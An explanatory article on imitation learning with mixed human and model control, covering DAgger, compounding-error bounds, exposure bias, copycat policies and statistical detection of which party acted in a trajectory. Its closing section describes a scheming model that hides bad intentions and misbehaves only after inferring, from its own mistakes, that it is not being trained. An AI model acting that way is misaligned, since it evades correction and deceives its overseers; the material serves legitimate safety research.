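# Interleaving human and model actions within one imitation-learning trajectory

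## What it means to interleave human and model actions

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns a task from examples of someone performing it. The examples originally came from people, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the field more broadly, as learning from the behaviour of any proficient agent, so a planning algorithm or a stronger model can also provide them. It suits tasks where good behaviour is easier to show than to specify. For example, most drivers can judge how hard to brake behind a cyclist on a wet road, but few people could write down a rule for it.

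The demonstrator is whoever sets the example, and the learner is the model that copies it. Papers also call the demonstrator an expert or teacher, and the learner a novice, student or imitator.

A car that either a person or a model can drive helps illustrate the remaining terms. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used a real test vehicle that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The stationary cars were simulated, and a safety driver watched over every run. At each moment the model received the car's position across the road, its heading and speed, the distances to the edges of the lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. It then output a steering angle and a speed. A person with a second steering wheel and set of pedals could take control by turning the wheel and give it back by pressing a button.

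An observation is the set of measurements at one moment, and an action is the steering angle and speed together. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. Both the person and the model have a policy, but only the model's is a neural network that engineers can retrain. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of observations and actions from the start of a drive to its end. The prefix is the part of the trajectory before the current moment.

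The simplest way to train the learner is behavioural cloning. The person drives alone, the car logs its measurements and the person's actions, and engineers fit a network that predicts the actions from the measurements. Let π be a policy and ℓ(s, π) the penalty when π departs from the demonstrator's choice in situation s. Behavioural cloning looks for the π with the smallest average penalty over the situations that the demonstrator reached. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that what matters in use is the average penalty over the situations that π itself reaches. The two averages can differ greatly because every action affects the next observation and errors can compound. For example, a car that drifts towards the verge is soon somewhere the person never drove.

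Interleaving is a response to that gap. The person and the model each control part of the trajectory, so the data include the trouble the model gets into and how the person gets out of it.

Ordinary driving now produces this kind of data. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses data from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that drive themselves under human supervision. Whenever the driver intervenes, the car saves the 30 seconds of driving before the intervention and the 30 seconds after it. Filtering left 11,162 of these segments, each with the model driving until the takeover and a person driving afterward.

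### Three questions about each step

Suppose the model is steering towards a parked van and the person turns the wheel to the left. Asking who produced that step combines three questions, which can have different answers.

One question is who chose the action that the car executed. That action moved the car, so it affected everything the sensors recorded afterwards.

Another concerns whose action the learner is trained to reproduce at each step, which need not be the action that was executed. For example, a model could steer a car while a person turns a wheel connected only to a recorder. Engineers could later train the model on the person's recorded actions, even though the model's actions steered the car. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) separates the two actions in its pseudocode. One line adds the demonstrator's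 action to the dataset, and the next applies a "decision rule" that picks the action to execute. The software library `imitation` makes the same separation when it runs DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the demonstrator labels. It saves only the demonstrator's actions, regardless of whose action was executed.

The last question is what the learner's input shows about either party's actions. Kelly and colleagues' model received no past actions, only measurements that past actions had influenced, such as speed. A language model, by contrast, reads its whole prefix, including every earlier action, but the prefix doesn't necessarily show who took each one. Engineers can add that information with a provenance label, which is a token, flag or format in the input that identifies who produced a step.

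The log often contains information that the learner does not receive. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) train robots from human corrections. They write a trajectory as a repeating sequence of observation, robot action and human action, with an indicator that equals 1 where the human intervened and 0 elsewhere. The human's entry is empty where the indicator is 0. Where it is 1, the robot's entry can still hold the action the policy would have taken, which was not executed. An engineer can use this log to tell who acted at every step and which steps have a human target. The policy chooses actions from observations alone, without the indicator.

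Even a single training target can combine human and model driving. The model in Ren and colleagues' cars plans six seconds ahead, so its target at any moment is the path the car followed over the next six seconds. Four seconds before a takeover, that path consists of four seconds of the model's driving and two of the person's. Drivers often intervene late, or when the model's plan was fine, so Ren and colleagues do not trust these paths as training targets. They train a separate network to score alternatives, such as the person's correction moved earlier in time or a variation on the model's plan. They replace the recorded path with the best alternative if it scores clearly higher, so the model may learn to copy a path that neither it nor a person ever drove.

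The choice of training target affects the model's success rate even when the recorded driving is the same. In a simulator that reconstructs real road scenes, the deployed model succeeded in 70.87% of trials. Training it to copy the logged paths raised the rate to 75.30%, and training it on the substituted targets instead raised it to 81.60%.

### Five schemes compared

Five schemes account for most of the work on mixed trajectories.

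In DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues, the learner takes over control of the run across successive rounds, while the demonstrator supplies the right action for every situation. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) apply a similar idea to text in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, choosing at random during training whether the model reads the true previous token (a word or piece of a word) or its own guess. In a takeover scheme, such as the one Kelly and colleagues used for a car, the learner drives until the human decides to step in. Shared control merges the human's and the model's commands into a single action. In *BlenDAgger*, for example, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) send a robot arm a weighted average of the two. Mid-run switching is used with language agents, which are language models that work through a task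 by issuing commands and reading the results. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) have a weaker model begin a programming task and a stronger one finish it.

| Scheme | Who chose the executed action? | Whose action is the training target? | What does the learner's input show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Demonstrator or learner, by weighted coin toss | The demonstrator's, at every step | The situation that past actions led to |
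| Scheduled sampling | Human-written text or learner, by weighted coin toss | The human-written text's, at every step | The earlier tokens, from either source |
| Takeover | Learner, until the human steps in | The human's, during the takeover | The situation that past actions led to |
| Shared control | Both, in one blended action | The blend | The situation that past actions led to |
| Mid-run switching | Learner at first, stronger model after the switch | The stronger model's, after the switch | Every earlier turn in full |

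"Executed" applies only loosely to scheduled sampling, which involves no physical action such as moving a car. A token counts as an executed action once it enters the prefix, because the model conditions all later predictions on it.

The table entries describe the basic form of each scheme, and variants differ most often in their training targets. According to Li and colleagues, some takeover methods also train the robot to imitate its own steps where the human did not intervene, and one of these methods gives less weight to the steps just before an intervention. Terms also vary, and writers on vehicle control may count a takeover as a kind of shared control. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) divides shared control into switching control, where authority passes from one party to the other, and blending control, where both inputs act at once.

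No row of the last column includes a provenance label, because none of the five schemes gives the learner one in its basic form. Lauffer and colleagues also do not tell the stronger model that another model produced the earlier turns, which are rewritten in the stronger model's own format before it takes over.

### Why it matters who acted

A learner can go wrong by knowing who acted, and it can go wrong by not knowing.

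Suppose a learner can tell its own steps from the demonstrator's, by a label or a difference in style. If its training targets only ever continue the person's driving, they don't determine how it behaves after its own steps. The car might keep a proper distance when a person has driven up to the queue but tailgate when the model has, and a test on the person's trajectories would miss the fault. The safety argument for hiding provenance from the learner is based on this worry that good behaviour on demonstrated steps need not carry over to the steps the model takes alone.

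A learner that cannot tell the person's steps from its own may also mistake its own actions for evidence about the world. When the person brakes, the braking is evidence about the road, because the person may have noticed a child whom the car's sensors missed. The learner's accidental braking is no such evidence, but a learner that treats the two alike may infer a hazard from it and keep braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses this family of errors as causal confusion and causal delusion, and gives "latching" as another name for a model's excessive reliance on its own history.

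*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A camera behind the driver records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver presses the brake. In the human's trajectories, the light coincides with braking so reliably that a cloned policy can predict the human's actions well by braking only when the light is on. When the model is driving, that rule can't tell it when to start braking, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed. If the dashboard is covered, the same network has to learn to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

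To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input of policies for a simulated car on a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. The demonstrations and network designs were otherwise the same. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed outright. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

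De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier driving simulation by Wang and colleagues that show the same reversal. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that did not, but it covered only about half the distance and collided about twice as often, though the collision counts varied widely. This is good evidence that accuracy on demonstrated steps can be misleading, but a habit of repeating the last action would produce the same pattern, so it does not establish that the policies had inferred who was driving.

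The problem has persisted. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further cases, including a driving policy that learns from its speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped. Each case has needed its own fix. The only general fix is to ask the demonstrator for new labels during the run, which takes a lot of work.

In de Haan and colleagues' basic comparison, the demonstrator produced every training step. A provenance label would have had the same value throughout, so it could not have taught the policies anything. The label becomes informative only when the data includes steps from both the human and the model, as an interleaved trajectory does.

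## How a learner's errors change the steps that follow

A learner can choose the right action on 99% of demonstrated steps and still fail when it acts alone, because one wrong action changes what it observes before choosing the next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

### The quadratic bound

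Ross and colleagues give the exact statement. A run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. J(π) is the expected total cost of a run under policy π, and π* is the demonstrator's policy. The error rate ε is the learner's chance of choosing a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If the learner and the demonstrator drive the same road under identical conditions, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, their cars stay together until the learner's first mistake. Up to that point, the learner meets only situations from the demonstrator's drive. If eₜ is the learner's error rate at step t of the demonstrator's drives, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ. After that mistake, the error rates on demonstrated steps no longer limit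 the learner's loss, which in the worst case is the maximum of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra loss is at most T × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T). The error rates average ε, so they sum to Tε, and the expected extra loss is at most T²ε.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, a learner whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make one mistake per run on average. The bound allows 100, which is a mistake at every step. Even for a learner that never recovers from a mistake, the actual number depends on when the errors occur.

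| Where the 1% of errors fall in the demonstrator's runs | Chance that the learner's run contains a mistake | Expected wrong steps in the learner's run |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the first step | 100% | 100 |
| Evenly, with a 1% chance at each step | 63% | 37 |
| On every step of 1 run in 100 | 1% | 1 |

No general bound can grow more slowly than T²ε, because the learner's cost grows that fast in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper in which the cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε, which comes to the full 100 with these numbers. They also cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, whose formula gives about 28.7 mistakes. In that example, the sequence takes two values and a second mistake undoes the first, so the learner sometimes recovers by chance.

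The bound assumes a cost of 1 for every step after the first mistake, which rules out recovery. This is realistic for a car that has gone over a cliff, but not for one that any driver could steer back from the verge within seconds. Ross and colleagues measure the difference with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes every later step. If the demonstrator can recover quickly, u stays small however long the run is, but if nobody can repair the mistake, u can be as large as T, the number of steps in the run.

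Behavioural cloning can still do badly when u is small. The person could steer back from the verge but never had to, so the demonstrations don't show how. The learner needs training in the situations it reaches itself. DAgger provides that training, which gives it a bound of about uTε.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple linear model trained to predict a person's steering in a racing game from the screen image. It predicted held-out steering almost as well as the steering it had trained on, so it had not just memorised the data. Yet it failed three or four times per lap when it drove, and no amount of extra data fixed this. When the teacher instead corrected the model's own driving, the same number of labels brought failures close to zero.

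Bagnell also recommends treating T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can affect later ones. A long drive of many short, independent manoeuvres then has a small T. The analysis also assumes that runs end and start afresh. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that this assumption suits a driver who gets a new car after every crash better than one with only one car.

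### When length stops mattering

The table's second column suggests a better measure of the danger than ε. Let p be the chance that a run contains any mistake. If a run can lose at most R in reward, the expected loss is at most pR. The quadratic bound is in effect the case where both values are at their worst, with p = Tε and R = T.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that works with whole runs in this way. The result applies to cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. Over a run, these penalties add up to the negative log-probability of the entire series of actions, so minimising them fits complete trajectories as well as single steps.

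Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is one of the |Π| candidates the learner chooses from. After n demonstrations, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is at most of order R log|Π| / n, which does not depend directly on the length T. For example, if a correct solution to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, learning to produce thousand-step solutions takes no more demonstrations than learning to produce ten-step ones, if the set of candidate policies is no larger. If every step carries its own reward, R grows with T, so the bound also grows, but only linearly.

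When labeling cost is counted by the whole trajectory, as it is here, no interactive method can improve on cloning in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object that people often pay for labels by the step. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the learner, picks one situation from the run and asks the demonstrator what to do there. Let μ, the counterpart of u above, be the largest loss in performance that one mistake can cause if the demonstrator then takes over. With N such labels, Stagger's shortfall is of order μT log|Π| / N. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a demonstrated step, the same budget buys CN demonstrated steps, and cloning's shortfall is of order RT log|Π| / (CN).

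Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. For instance, if a run is worth 100 and recovering from a mistake loses at most 2 of that, an interactive label is worth buying if it costs well under 50 times as much as a demonstrated step. On several simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, Stagger matched or beat cloning with half as many labels.

### When errors grow exponentially

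The quadratic bound can be useless for robots because it counts each action as either right or wrong. That makes sense for words or chess moves, but a steering angle can take any value in a range, and a learner almost never reproduces it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which n samples bring the learner within about 1/n of the right value on average, yet its rate of exact matches stays at zero. The error rate ε is then 1, and the bound exceeds the highest possible cost.

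Small errors can grow exponentially over later steps, even when error is measured by how far the learner's action is from the demonstrator's. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for systems that look easy, where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when nobody is steering and when the demonstrator is, and the demonstrator's policy is smooth and deterministic. For any learner with a similarly simple policy, some system in this family makes the learner's error when acting on its own over T steps at least proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on demonstrated steps, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

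The proof pairs two possible systems with two demonstrators. Each demonstrator keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to identify which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but a poor imitation. A learner that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of them, and its small errors then compound. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy tested.

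More complicated policies can escape this result. Examples are diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, and policies that use action chunking, which choose several actions at once and carry them out without new observations in between. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrator's trajectories cover the possible situations widely enough. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

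Later work helps explain why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which an ordinary policy's error grows as 2^T over T steps, while the bound for chunks of k actions is of order (k+1)^(T/k). With 100 steps and chunks of ten, this is a reduction from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁰. A policy that chooses every action separately, from an observation several steps old, gets the same reduction. The benefit therefore comes from predicting the demonstrator's actions from past situations, and does not require the learner to make fewer decisions.

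Rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible again but adds rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that for a broad class of methods without interaction, the total error cannot in general be lower than order T times the sum of the rounding error and the error from limited data.

### Exposure bias

A language model is trained to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. Exposure bias refers to both this mismatch and the growth of errors it may cause. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

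Researchers have disagreed about how much harm exposure bias does. Ranzato and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, when text generators were mostly recurrent networks, and proposed training models on their own output. Tianxing He and colleagues later tested the idea directly by giving language models human-written prefixes in place of the models' own. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations should have become much better, but the improvement was small and did not seem to grow with the length of the text. They suggested that models can recover from their own mistakes. In 2022 Arora and colleagues analysed text generation as imitation learning and found that errors do accumulate and make the text worse. The usual measure of a language model, its accuracy in predicting human text, misses this because it tests the model only on human prefixes.

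Later theory suggests that whether errors grow with length depends on how well the model can represent its source. If it can represent the source exactly, the result of Foster and colleagues applies and errors need not grow with length. Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where it cannot, as when a small model learns from the output of a much larger one. They measure the gap between the model and its source by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when both produce every text with the same probability. In their examples, the best available model is within ε² of the source, but ordinary training produces one whose distance is of order Tε², where T is the length of the text, until that distance reaches a ceiling.

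No training objective that sums a separate loss for each token, including those of interactive methods such as DAgger, can avoid this growth in general. An estimator that avoids it exists but takes an impractical amount of computation. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how large the effect is in any particular language model.

Training on the learner's own text also has advantages that a poor fit between learner and teacher cannot explain. In on-policy distillation, the learner writes and a stronger model shows what it would have written at each point. Sriraman and colleagues note that this beats ordinary cloning even when the two models have the same architecture, so that the learner could in principle copy its teacher exactly. They propose that the reason is noise in the teacher's actions. The teacher usually follows a good policy but takes a random action with probability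 η at each step.

Noise hurts cloning because a long demonstration is rarely free of it. If 5% of steps are random, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain no random steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations cloning needs to match the noise-free teacher grows exponentially with length. For on-policy distillation, the number grows only with the square of the length, because the teacher's random actions never affect the course of the run.

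Experiments compared a version of on-policy distillation with cloning on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher whose word choices were made much more random. On-policy distillation clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy and roughly equalled it when the teacher was clean.

### Copying one's last action

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) identified the copycat problem, in which a learner repeats its previous action, as the most common form of causal confusion. A learner that sees the last few camera frames can often infer the driver's last action, and people usually continue what they were doing.

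Suppose a demonstration covers 100 steps at a traffic light, and the driver brakes for the first 50 and accelerates for the last 50. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the step when the driver sets off, so its error rate on the demonstration is about 0.01, as in the example above. When the policy drives, its own previous action is always to brake, so it never moves and gets all of the last 50 steps wrong.

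Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in six simulated robots. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the demonstrators' runs and once on the learners'. The learners' actions were easier to predict for all six robots. For the humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.693 on the demonstrator's runs and 0.018 on the learner's. The more predictable a learner was relative to its demonstrator, the less reward it tended to earn. Some learners controlling a robot meant to run never started to move.

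More data of the same kind may not help, because copying the previous action also predicts held-out demonstrations well. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) therefore describes the problem as a shortcut from the history to the next action, not as over-fitting. Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the learner's internal representation. They trained the learner to prevent this recovery, but let it keep any information about the previous action that also helps predict the next one. This improved performance in a variety of tasks without new labels.

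In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that action copying is a severe case of covariate shift, not a problem with causes. The previous action predicts the next one very well when the demonstrator is acting, but once the learner acts, its mistakes enter the input it relies on. They argue that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that influenced the demonstrator, so cloning would have found the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a model able to represent the demonstrator. They accept that a hidden cause would be different. If the driver brakes for something that the car's sensors miss, even unlimited demonstrations will not fix the learner.

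If the problem is covariate shift, its size can be measured by c, the largest ratio, across all situations, of the learner's probability of reaching a situation to the demonstrator's. When the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, Spencer and colleagues bound cloning's extra cost by the smaller of Tcuε and T²ε. With ε = 0.01, T = 100, u = 1 and c = 5, the bound is 5 instead of 100. When c is finite, as it is here, they can correct the shift without querying the demonstrator again, by running the learner in a simulator to find which situations it reaches and adjusting the training to match. If the learner reaches situations that the demonstrator never visits, c is infinite and the quadratic cost can be unavoidable without further help from the demonstrator.

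They also found that plain cloning does very well on the benchmarks researchers commonly used, because the learner can represent the demonstrator there. Success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle compounding error.

### What the situation reveals about who acted

The ratio that Spencer and colleagues use to measure covariate shift also measures how strongly a situation indicates that the learner has been driving. If the learner ends up beside the verge five times as often as the demonstrator, finding the car there multiplies by five the odds that the learner has been driving. If the car is somewhere the demonstrator never goes, the learner must have been driving. A well-trained learner produces less of this evidence because its ratios are close to 1 almost everywhere.

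A learner's observations can reveal who acted, even when its input contains no past actions and no label identifying who took them. In an interleaved run, they can still reveal the learner's earlier actions after a person takes over. For example, if the learner drives to the verge and a person then steers back to the middle of the lane, the first few observations after the takeover still show a position that the person would not have driven to.

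## How much a trajectory reveals about who acted

A car's position beside the verge shifts the odds about who has been driving, and so does every action in a run. Let h be the prefix at some step and a the action that followed it. The step's likelihood ratio is

r = π*(a | h) / π(a | h)

The ratio r is the probability that the demonstrator would choose a after h, divided by the probability that the learner would. If r is 2, the step doubles the odds that the demonstrator acted, and if r is ½, it halves them.

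### Adding up small differences

When one party produced the whole run, the ratios of its T steps multiply together. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log odds after the run = log odds before it + log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_T

With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The car's response to the steering drops out of the sum because a given steering angle turns the car by the same amount whoever chose it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same score to essays that either a person or an AI may have written. The score keeps all the information needed for the best possible decision, while a cruder score can lose some of it.

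While the demonstrator is acting, the average value of log r after a given prefix is

D(π* ‖ π) = Σ π*(a | h) log [π*(a | h) / π(a | h)]

where the sum runs over all possible actions. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so the evidence moves towards the truth on average. While the learner is acting, log r averages −D(π ‖ π*), which can differ in size.

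Suppose each step is a choice between two equally good words, "begin" and "start". The demonstrator writes "begin" 50% of the time and the learner 60%. Seeing "begin" multiplies the odds in favor of the demonstrator by 0.83, and seeing "start" multiplies them by 1.25. The KL divergence between their word choices is about 0.02 nats per step in either direction.

Ten such steps supply 0.2 nats on average, which is too little to identify confidently who acted. Schnell explains that if both parties are equally likely beforehand, no detector can be right more often than (1 + TV)/2. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two parties give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), which here is √0.1, or about 0.32, so accuracy cannot exceed about 66%. The best detector for the two words reaches about 63%.

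After 200 steps the expected log odds are 4. Starting from even odds, that is about 55 to 1, or 98% confidence. Pinsker's bound on total variation distance is no longer informative, because it exceeds 1.

These figures are averages, so the 98% applies only to a run that contains exactly the expected amount of evidence. In the two-word example, the log odds after 200 steps have a standard deviation of about 2.8, and in roughly 8% of runs they favor the wrong party. The best possible detector is therefore right about 92% of the time. Real detectors do worse because they have to estimate both policies.

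The starting odds also matter. If the demonstrator produces only 1 run in 100, the same 4 nats of evidence for the demonstrator give only a 36% probability that the demonstrator produced the run. Schnell gives a similar example in which a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and clears 95% of human ones. If only 1% of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being AI-written.

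More steps never make the best detector worse, but they help only where the policies differ. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that any fixed difference eventually becomes detectable with enough independent samples, because the total variation distance approaches 1 exponentially fast. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the number of samples required as of order 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one sample. For the two words δ is 0.1, which suggests about 100 steps. But the steps of a trajectory are not independent samples. If a person and a learner drive differently in a city centre but identically on a motorway, an extra hour of motorway driving doesn't help the detector. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) finds that a detector needs more sentences as the human-like share of a machine's writing grows.

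### One telling mistake

A single step can also be strong evidence of who acted. Suppose the model makes a certain mistake on 1% of its steps and a human makes it on 0.01%. Seeing the mistake once makes the odds that the model acted 100 times higher. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, for the model and about 1% for a human.

The absence of the mistake is much weaker evidence. A hundred clean steps multiply the odds that the human acted by only about 2.7, so a run of 100 steps with exactly one mistake still favours the model by about 37 to 1.

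This one mistake supplies an average of about 0.036 nats of evidence per model step, less than twice the rate in the two-word example. But before the mistake an observer may slightly favour the human, and one step later it has strong evidence for the model. An average rate of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how long a model can act without being identified.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, found the same pattern in simulated chess matches, some played honestly and some with secret help from a chess engine. Each game multiplies a running total by an evidence factor, which stands in for the likelihood ratio but requires only a model of honest play. In one assisted match, the total passed 100 at the tenth game. Almost all the growth came from two surprising games, the fourth and the tenth, which each multiplied the total by about 18. Ordinary games slowly reduced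 it.

The average rate still predicted how long detection takes over many matches. With heavy assistance, the log of the total grew by 0.313 per game, so it should reach log 100 after 14.7 games, and the median in the simulation was 14. An observer who checks after every game and flags a player once the total reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever flagging an honest player. The same limit holds for exact likelihood ratios, so a learner could check its own prefix at every step.

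### Where the evidence comes from

The most obvious evidence of who acted is style, such as the words a writer prefers or how sharply a driver turns the wheel. Context also matters, because the likelihood ratio compares what each party does after a particular prefix. In Turk and Polson's simulations, assisted players tended to play well just after the hardest positions. They can match honest players in average accuracy and in how often they choose the engine's top-ranked move, so a detector that relies on those measures misses them, but the order of their moves still distinguishes them.

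The state reached is also evidence of who acted, but it overlaps with the evidence from the actions. If the log contains every action, the car's position beside the verge adds no evidence, because we have already counted the steering that took it there. An observer who has only the latest camera frame can use the position as indirect evidence of the missing actions.

There is an exception when the demonstrator knows something that the log leaves out. What happens after an action is then evidence about who chose it, so it no longer drops out of the sum. For example, suppose a car brakes and a child the sensors had missed then steps into view. This is more likely if a human driver saw the child and braked than if the learner braked by accident.

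A switch between the human and the model also leaves a trace. The steering may become smoother partway through a run, or an essay's sentences may suddenly get longer. An observer can notice such a change without already knowing how the human or the model behaves, but needs more information to tell which part is the human's.

Recording artefacts unrelated to skill or judgement can reveal who acted. Timestamps may show that the person takes longer to respond than the model, and one party's text may contain formatting that the other's lacks. A mark that appears on all of the learner's steps and none of the demonstrator's is enough to identify who took each step, however well the learner imitates.

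In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether earlier turns in a conversation were their own, and encountered several of these cues. When another model reworded a passage of reasoning, Anthropic's models were more likely to say it wasn't theirs. Some models were more likely to claim programming runs that had succeeded than runs that had failed, which suggests a bias about outcomes more than recognition. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue, and removing them changed its answers substantially. A correct answer about authorship is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises its own behaviour, unless the experimenters have ruled out such artefacts.

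### When the switch points are unknown

In an interleaved run, the human and the model each produce some of the steps, so adding up the evidence from all the steps doesn't show who produced each one. A hidden Markov model treats the actor's identity as a hidden variable and estimates, for each step, the probability that the model produced it. This requires the likelihood ratio of each step and the probability s that control switches between one step and the next.

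The calculation first moves forward through the run. If p is the probability that the learner took the previous step, the probability that it takes the next one is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s before the observer sees the action. The action's likelihood ratio then updates this probability. A second pass works backward from the end, using later steps as evidence about earlier ones. Combining the two passes gives the probability that the learner took each step, given the whole run.

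For example, suppose s is 0.01 and the starting odds are even. Step 50 contains a mistake that the learner is 100 times as likely as the demonstrator to make. Step 60 contains an action that is 100 times as likely to be taken by the demonstrator as by the learner. At all other steps, both are equally likely to take the observed action.

| Step | Chance that the learner acted, judged from the run up to that step | Chance that the learner acted, judged from the whole run |
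|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |
| 52 | 97% | 75% |
| 55 | 94% | 50% |
| 58 | 92% | 25% |
| 60 | 8% | 8% |

The mistake at step 50 counts against the steps around it because control rarely changes hands. The action at step 60 shows that control probably switched between those two steps, but not where. An engineer with the complete log can use the last column, but a learner choosing its next action has only the prefix and must use the middle column.

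Frequent switching makes it harder to infer who acted. If a fair coin toss picks the actor at every step, neighbouring steps give no information about who took a particular step. At 0.02 nats per step, the best guess about a single step is then right at most 55% of the time. A constant s is also unrealistic for human takeovers, since people tend to step in when something is going wrong.

Other methods do not use a switching probability. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, average the scores of neighbouring tokens, because single scores are noisy and authorship usually persists for a phrase or more. A wide window reduces the noise, but near a boundary it mixes in the other author's tokens. For each token, their method therefore uses the widest window whose result is still compatible with the results from all narrower windows.

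Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, look for boundaries between authors at the points where the average scores before and after differ most relative to the noise. They prove that the error in locating a boundary is at most of order σ² log N / Δ², where σ² is the variance of the scores, Δ is the difference between the two authors' average scores, and N is the number of scored units. In the two-word example, σ²/Δ² is about 25, so a boundary could be uncertain by tens of steps. The method also needs segments longer than that, so it would usually miss a five-step takeover in such a run unless one of the five steps was unmistakably human.

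### Spotting a mistake and avoiding it

The learner itself may infer who acted. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, an essay on Ryan Greenblatt's ideas, considers a model that hides bad intentions and misbehaves only when it is sure training cannot correct it. Halfway through an answer, the model notices a mistake no human would have made. It concludes that it wrote the text itself and that this is not a training example.

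The essay's argument relies on the premise that discrimination is often easier than generation. For example, a model trained on human-written functions that are all exactly 100 lines long may often miss that length because it has to plan the whole function from the first line, whereas counting the lines afterwards is easy.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a text states a large number and then its prime factors. A demonstrator can produce such a text by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but a model writing from left to right has to factor the number, which researchers believe is intractable when it is the product of two large random primes. Checking a proposed answer only requires multiplying the factors and testing that they are prime.

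*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that a model's rate of invalid outputs is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies outputs as valid or invalid. A model that often misclassifies outputs must therefore often produce invalid ones, but the result doesn't guarantee that a model that classifies well will also generate well.

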